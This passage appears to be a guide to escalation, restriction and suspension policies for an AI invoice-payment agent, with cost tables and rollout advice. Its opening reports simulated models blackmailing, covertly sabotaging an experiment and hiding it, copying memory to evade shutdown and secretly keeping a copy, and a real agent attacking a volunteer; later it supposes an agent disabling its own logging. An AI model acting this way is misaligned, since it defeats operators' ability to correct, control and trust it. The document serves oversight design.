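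Success on the original test can still mislead. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on similar scenarios and almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. Lynch and colleagues add that its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7% when researchers suppressed its internal signs of recognising a test.

Their summer 2026 follow-up found new kinds of misbehaviour in newer models. In one scenario, a research agent objected twice to an experiment, and the project leader restricted its right to post in the discussion. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid the interference in 11. Ten other models never interfered covertly in 200 runs, although most sometimes intervened openly. The researchers don't report a version without the restriction, so it is unclear whether the restriction provoked the sabotage or the agent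 acted only because it objected to the experiment.

In another simulation, Gemini had instructions to comply gracefully with shutdown, but it copied its memory to a public site. When the operator told it to remove the copy, it secretly kept another.

These simulations show that an agent can react badly to a restriction or a shutdown, but not how often deployed agents will. The researchers searched for striking failures and adjusted the scenarios to particular models, so the rates they found are probably higher than in ordinary work. But models may also behave better when they suspect a test, which would make the measured rates too low. In at least one comparable real case, an agent known as MJ Rathbun published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code, though it was reacting to the rejection rather than to a threatened shutdown.

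An operator can reduce the risk without giving up suspension. The software that suspends the agent should be outside the agent's control, and it doesn't need to warn the agent beforehand. If the agent has to help by finishing a record, the instruction should state what to do and why. The operator should also give a restricted agent a way to raise an objection with a person. Limiting the agent's access matters most, since the models in the 2025 test could blackmail the engineer only because they could read private emails and send messages. The invoice agent needs access to a mailbox of invoices, but not to the finance director's emails about replacing it.

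## A worked escalation policy for one agent

The company with the invoice agent can fit most of its policy into one table and a few rules about the agent's record. The table depends on what each mistake costs. These are the illustrative costs from earlier sections: a warning costs €1 and stops half of the harmful payments, an approval hold costs €10 and stops 90%, and a wrongful block costs €50. The company sorts violations into three classes of harm:

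- reversible, such as a duplicate payment that an honest supplier returns (€30 of a clerk's time)
- costly, such as a payment for goods that nobody ordered, where the company recovers only part of the money (€1,000)
- irreversible or affecting others, such as a payment to a fraudster (€10,000)

The last figure has some basis in data. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), the bureau tried to freeze stolen transfers in 3,900 cases and froze 58% of the money. At that rate, a company that sends a fraudster €24,000 loses about €10,000. The average loss is probably higher, because the victims in these cases presumably reported them quickly. In a survey by AFP (2026), the American association of corporate treasurers, 20% of organisations that had experienced payments fraud recovered nothing and 30% recovered more than three-quarters of their losses.

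### The starting rung

Confidence here means the share of flags of a given type that turn out to be right. Each cell shows the response with the lowest average cost, calculated in the same way as the blocking threshold:

| Harm if the action goes ahead | Low confidence (1%) | Medium (20%) | High (90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Log (€0.30) | Warning (€4) | Block (€5) |
| Costly | Warning (€6) | Hold (€30) | Block (€5) |
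| Irreversible or affecting others | Hold (€20) | Block (€40) | Block (€5) |

For a costly violation at medium confidence, for example, logging costs €200 on average, a warning €101, a hold €30 and a block €40. A high-confidence flag leads to a block even when the harm is small, because the block will seldom stop a harmless payment. The operator can repeat the calculation for confidence levels between the columns. For a costly violation, the response changes from a hold to a block at about 27% confidence.

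### How the record moves the agent up or down

1. Flags with the same cause count once, and a flag that proves wrong comes off the record.
2. After a second flag within ten tasks, every flagged action gets a response one rung higher, up to a block. This lasts until the agent completes 50 tasks without a flag.
3. After a third flag within ten tasks, the agent may pay only established suppliers, and no more than €5,000 at a time. Someone investigates the same day and suspends the agent if the flags have no common cause.
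4. An attempt to disable a control, such as logging or approvals, leads straight to suspension.
5. A restricted or suspended agent returns to full powers only after someone has repaired the cause and tested the repair, and the agent has then completed 64 tasks without a flag while a clerk approves each payment.

The rules use the record as evidence of a fault rather than as a threat, because sanctions didn't change the worst offender's behavior in a town simulated by Hyland-Wood and colleagues.

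The window is short because even a sound agent gets about ten false flags a month if it makes 2,000 payments in that time. If flags are independent, a sound agent will trigger the second rule about five times a year and the third about once a decade. A faulty agent that triggers flags on 5% of its payments will reach the third rule after about 370 payments on average, or less than a week's work.

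### Five events

The table of starting rungs settles the first three events:

| Event | Chance and size of harm | Log | Warning | Hold | Block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reads a supplier file outside its task | 1%, €30 | **€0.30** | €1.15 | €10.03 | €49.50 |
| It pays an €80 invoice without a matching order | 20%, €80 | €16 | **€9** | €11.60 | €40 |
| It changes a supplier's bank details after an email request | 1%, €10,000 | €100 | €51 | **€20** | €49.50 |

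Logging is enough when the agent reads the file, because reading it changes nothing. The company should still block the agent from emailing outsiders soon after reading it. Reading a file of passwords calls for more than logging, and *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) lists it among the actions to block outright.

The €80 invoice gets a warning that names the missing order. At the same confidence, a hold costs less than a warning once the amount exceeds about €110. A dishonest supplier could stay under that limit by sending many small invoices, so the policy applies it to each supplier's 30-day total of payments without an order.

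The change of bank details is on hold while a manager phones the supplier, using a number that must come from the company's own records. One respondent to AFP's survey described a colleague who checked new bank details by calling the number in the fraudster's email. The company kept its money only because its system failed to save the new details and a later wire transfer bounced. Of the eight precautions against email fraud in the survey, calling a number from official records received the most "very effective" ratings (63%), though these are treasurers' opinions rather than measured results.

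The fourth event is a third flag within ten tasks. If 1% of agents are faulty to begin with, three flags and seven clean tasks raise the chance of a fault to 88%. A faulty agent would cost the company €17,000 a week in missed fraud, as in the earlier suspension example. Restricting the agent costs €600 a week and prevents 90% of that loss, for an expected net saving of about €12,900. Suspending it costs €3,000 a week and prevents all of the loss, for an expected net saving of about €12,000. Restriction is slightly better unless it prevents less than 84% of the loss, which is why the policy suspends an agent whose flags have no common cause.

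The restriction would still be worth imposing if the chance of a fault before the three flags had been only one in 18,000, rather than the assumed 1%.

In the fifth event, the agent tries to switch off its own logging. The software blocks the attempt and suspends the agent. If an agent that can disable controls got all ten of a week's fraudulent payments through, the loss would be €100,000. A €3,000 suspension is better than no action if there is more than a 3% chance that the agent is faulty or under someone else's control. A restriction would be cheaper than suspension up to a chance of 24%, but only if it still prevented 90% of the loss. If the agent could get around the restriction so that it prevented only half the loss, suspension would be cheaper above about 5%. The company should also ask why the agent had permission to change the logging.

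### The yearly cost

Suppose the agent pays 24,000 invoices a year and four triggers produce the flags below. The number of flags from each trigger and the share that are correct are assumptions, chosen so that about 0.5% of harmless payments are flagged.

| Trigger | Flags a year | Share right | Harm | Log everything | This policy | Block everything flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible duplicate | 50 | 20% | €30 | €300 | €200 (warning) | €2,000 |
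| No matching order | 50 | 20% | €1,000 | €10,000 | €1,500 (hold) | €2,000 |
| Changed bank details | 40 | 1% | €10,000 | €4,000 | €800 (hold) | €1,980 |
| Account doesn't match the register | 2 | 90% | €10,000 | €18,000 | €10 (block) | €10 |
| Total | 142 | | | €32,300 | €2,510 | €5,990 |

The policy is bound to win this comparison, because its table picks the cheapest response under the same assumptions. It can still lose if the assumptions are wrong:

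| Changed assumption | Log everything | This policy | Block everything flagged | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wrongful block costs €10 | €32,300 | €2,502 | €1,198 | Block everything |
| Reviewers stop 13.6% of harmful payments, as in Anthropic's test | €32,300 | €13,206 | €5,990 | Block everything |
| Running the policy costs an extra €5,000 a year | €32,300 | €7,510 | €5,990 | Block everything |
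| Every loss is 2% of the assumed size | €646 | €991 | €5,990 | Log everything |

Blocking everything becomes cheaper than the policy if a wrongful block costs less than about €21, or if reviewers stop fewer than about 65% of harmful payments. Logging everything is cheapest only if losses are at most about 3% of the assumed size. Even a company that recovered 75% of stolen money would lose €6,000 of a €24,000 payment, so logging is unlikely to be the cheapest choice for this agent.

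Running costs are a more serious objection. The policy saves only €3,480 a year compared with blocking every flagged payment, which would pay for about 70 hours of work at €50 an hour. A company with one such agent might sensibly block them all and have a clerk review them. With 50 agents on the same rules, the saving would be €174,000 a year.

### Introducing the policy

The company should first run each trigger in log-only mode, in which the software records what it would have done but doesn't intervene. Someone then checks how many flags were right. A clerk should keep approving payments during the trial, because the software won't stop a fraudulent one.

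A live trial of the trigger for missing orders would take about a year to collect 50 flags, at about four a month, but running the trigger on last year's payments gives the same number at once. If 10 of the 50 are correct, the true share of correct flags is probably between 11% and 33%, and a hold is the cheapest response for most of that range. Rare frauds are harder to measure. If 1% of changes to bank details are fraudulent, there is a two-in-three chance that a year's 40 flags include no fraud, so the company also needs to test that trigger with forged requests.

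*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) describes a log-only trial of a detector for AI-written reports in which a system error had turned into plausible but false content. Wu set the conditions for enforcement before reading the trial data, to avoid bending them in the detector's favour. On its first run, the detector mistook a star-rating field shared by about ten sources for suspicious repetition, an error that would have recurred every day. After Wu fixed it, the detector raised no flags for 26 days.

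Wu then found that turning enforcement on would have changed nothing, because the program never loaded the file containing the setting. Even after this was fixed, the detector's verdicts on the first day came too late to lower the quality scores. Over the next 12 recorded days the detector flagged nothing, so Wu reported its precision as undefined rather than perfect.

The company should first enforce the most reliable trigger, the one for accounts that don't match the register. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), a defence system for AI agents, adds an intermediate step. A new policy runs silently on a sample of live traffic, engineers examine where it disagrees with the current one, and the new policy then takes effect for a limited group.

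Rules based on running totals need extra care. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) warns that such a rule, if switched on directly, counts usage from earlier in the current period and can block immediately. A new 30-day limit could therefore stop an honest supplier's next invoice.

Staff should also rehearse suspension and restoration on a quiet day. In *AESP* (2026), a protocol for payments by AI agents, a freeze rejects all of the agent's pending approval requests, blocks new actions and survives restarts. During the rehearsal, staff should check that a clerk receives the rejected invoices. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) proposes cryptographic proof of which person authorised a halted agent to resume. For one company, a signed log entry is probably enough.

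### A deadline that makes blocking costly

Suppose an invoice for €24,000 is due at 5 p.m., paying late would cost €2,000, and the supplier's bank details changed this morning. If a manager can call the supplier in time, a hold is still the best response. If nobody can, and the chance of fraud is 1%, refusing the payment costs €1,980 on average, compared with €51 for letting it through with a warning. Refusal becomes cheaper only when the chance of fraud exceeds about 29%.

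But fraudsters invent deadlines, and AFP advises companies to examine urgent payments closely. The policy should recognise a deadline only if it appears in the original contract or order. Paying the supplier's previously verified account may be safer than refusing the payment or trusting the new details.

Several such payments may fall due before anyone can confirm the changes. *ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a batch of four payments of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units. The company has approved a replacement recipient for each payment but expects to use at most one. Suppose only the 12-unit payment should go to its replacement. If the rule caps replacement payments at 12 units in total, a hijacked agent can pay the 12 units to the old recipient and send the three smaller payments, which also total 12 units, to their replacements. All 24 units then go to the wrong recipients.

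If the rule instead allows only one replacement payment, at most 16 units are misdirected. Zheng and colleagues prove that no rule can do better without sometimes refusing a legitimate set of payments. If the 12-unit payment can wait for confirmation, the worst case falls to 8 units. In their main tests, on batches of 16 to 64 payments, limiting the number of replacements had a smaller advantage over a cap on value, reducing the worst case by 10% to 17%. The invoice agent could have a similar rule that allows one unconfirmed change a day for payments that can't wait and holds all other changes.

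### A suspension in the middle of a payment run

Suppose the agent tries to switch off its logging after sending 180 of 300 payments. The company has to suspend it without knowing whether payment 181 reached the bank.

Tallam requires the software to save a checkpoint before each action takes effect and to attach an idempotency token, a unique code that lets the receiving system recognise a repeat. If the bank supports such codes, resending payment 181 can't pay the supplier twice. Staff should use the bank's records to work out which payments remain, since the agent's notes are no longer trustworthy. The other 120 payments would take a clerk 12 hours at six minutes each, so the clerk should start with those due that day.

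### A model update

An update can make a good record nearly useless. Suppose thousands of clean payments have reduced the chance of a fault to 0.1%, and the developer's update has a 5% chance of introducing one. The chance of a fault is now about 5.1%, and it would still be 5% if the record had ruled out any fault before the update.

| | Before any flag | After one flag | After two in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
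| New agent, as in the earlier example | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| Agent just after the update | 5.1% | 35% | 84% |

The company should therefore restrict a newly updated agent after its first flag. If the agent makes 36 payments without a flag, which takes less than a day, the chance of a fault falls to 1%. This figure covers only faults that trigger flags often, so the company should also test unusual cases such as credit notes.

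Wang and colleagues suggest something similar for agents with too little history to judge. Their system uses a baseline from agents with similar goals if one is available. Otherwise, it starts with conservative thresholds and refines them as evidence accumulates.

A model update shouldn't erase an agent's whole record, because some faults don't come from the model. *TRACE* (2026) gives the example of an agent that skipped a required review of a $45,000 invoice because its written procedure omitted a newer rule requiring review of invoices above $25,000. A new model following the same procedure could make the same mistake, so that flag should stay until someone corrects the document.

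Each entry should also give the model version and the date of any repair. One of Wu's detectors reported a bug as a continuing failure after someone had fixed it.

### Comparison with published designs

Many published policies base the response on the amount of money involved or the type of action. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes an agent that may pay a $3,800 invoice from an established supplier without approval. To pay $50,000 to a new supplier, the agent needs approval from the manager who delegated authority to it and from a second person. That approval covers one payment and leaves the agent's limits unchanged, and the invoice company should copy this rule. The company also needs a trigger based on evidence of fraud, because these limits would do little to stop a forged €4,000 invoice in a familiar supplier's name.

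*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) offers a one-line rule: escalate to a person if the agent is unlikely to succeed, the action is irreversible or the cost exceeds a budget. The rule is easy to remember, but every bank transfer is arguably irreversible. If transfers count as irreversible, the company would have to review all 24,000 payments, which would take 2,400 hours a year.

*VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) describes a system with three outcomes. A prohibition overrides everything else, and unknown actions go to a person. In 60,000 synthetic cases, the system never allowed an action that it should have stopped, but on 150 cases based on European and Austrian rules, it was more cautious than two human judges. The invoice policy could adopt the rule for unknown actions if they are rare enough for reviewers to handle.

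*AgentTrust* (2026) assigns confidence scores based on the kind and number of warning signs: 0.80 for one kind, 0.95 for two and 0.97 for a suspicious sequence of actions. These scores rank the strength of the evidence and don't measure the share of flags that are right. If fraud is rare, flags with a score of 0.80 could still be wrong 99 times in 100.

Designs also differ in how they treat repetition. *AgentLTL* (2026) can stop a run after a set number of blocked attempts, though its main experiments didn't use that final step. The invoice policy adds a record that carries over between runs, because a fault can produce one flag today and another tomorrow.

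The closest published match to the invoice policy is the framework of Wang and colleagues, which scores financial exposure and ease of recovery and has several levels of containment. Their example treats an emergency as increasing the risk, but the invoice policy is slower to block when the urgency is real, because a wrongful block then does more harm.
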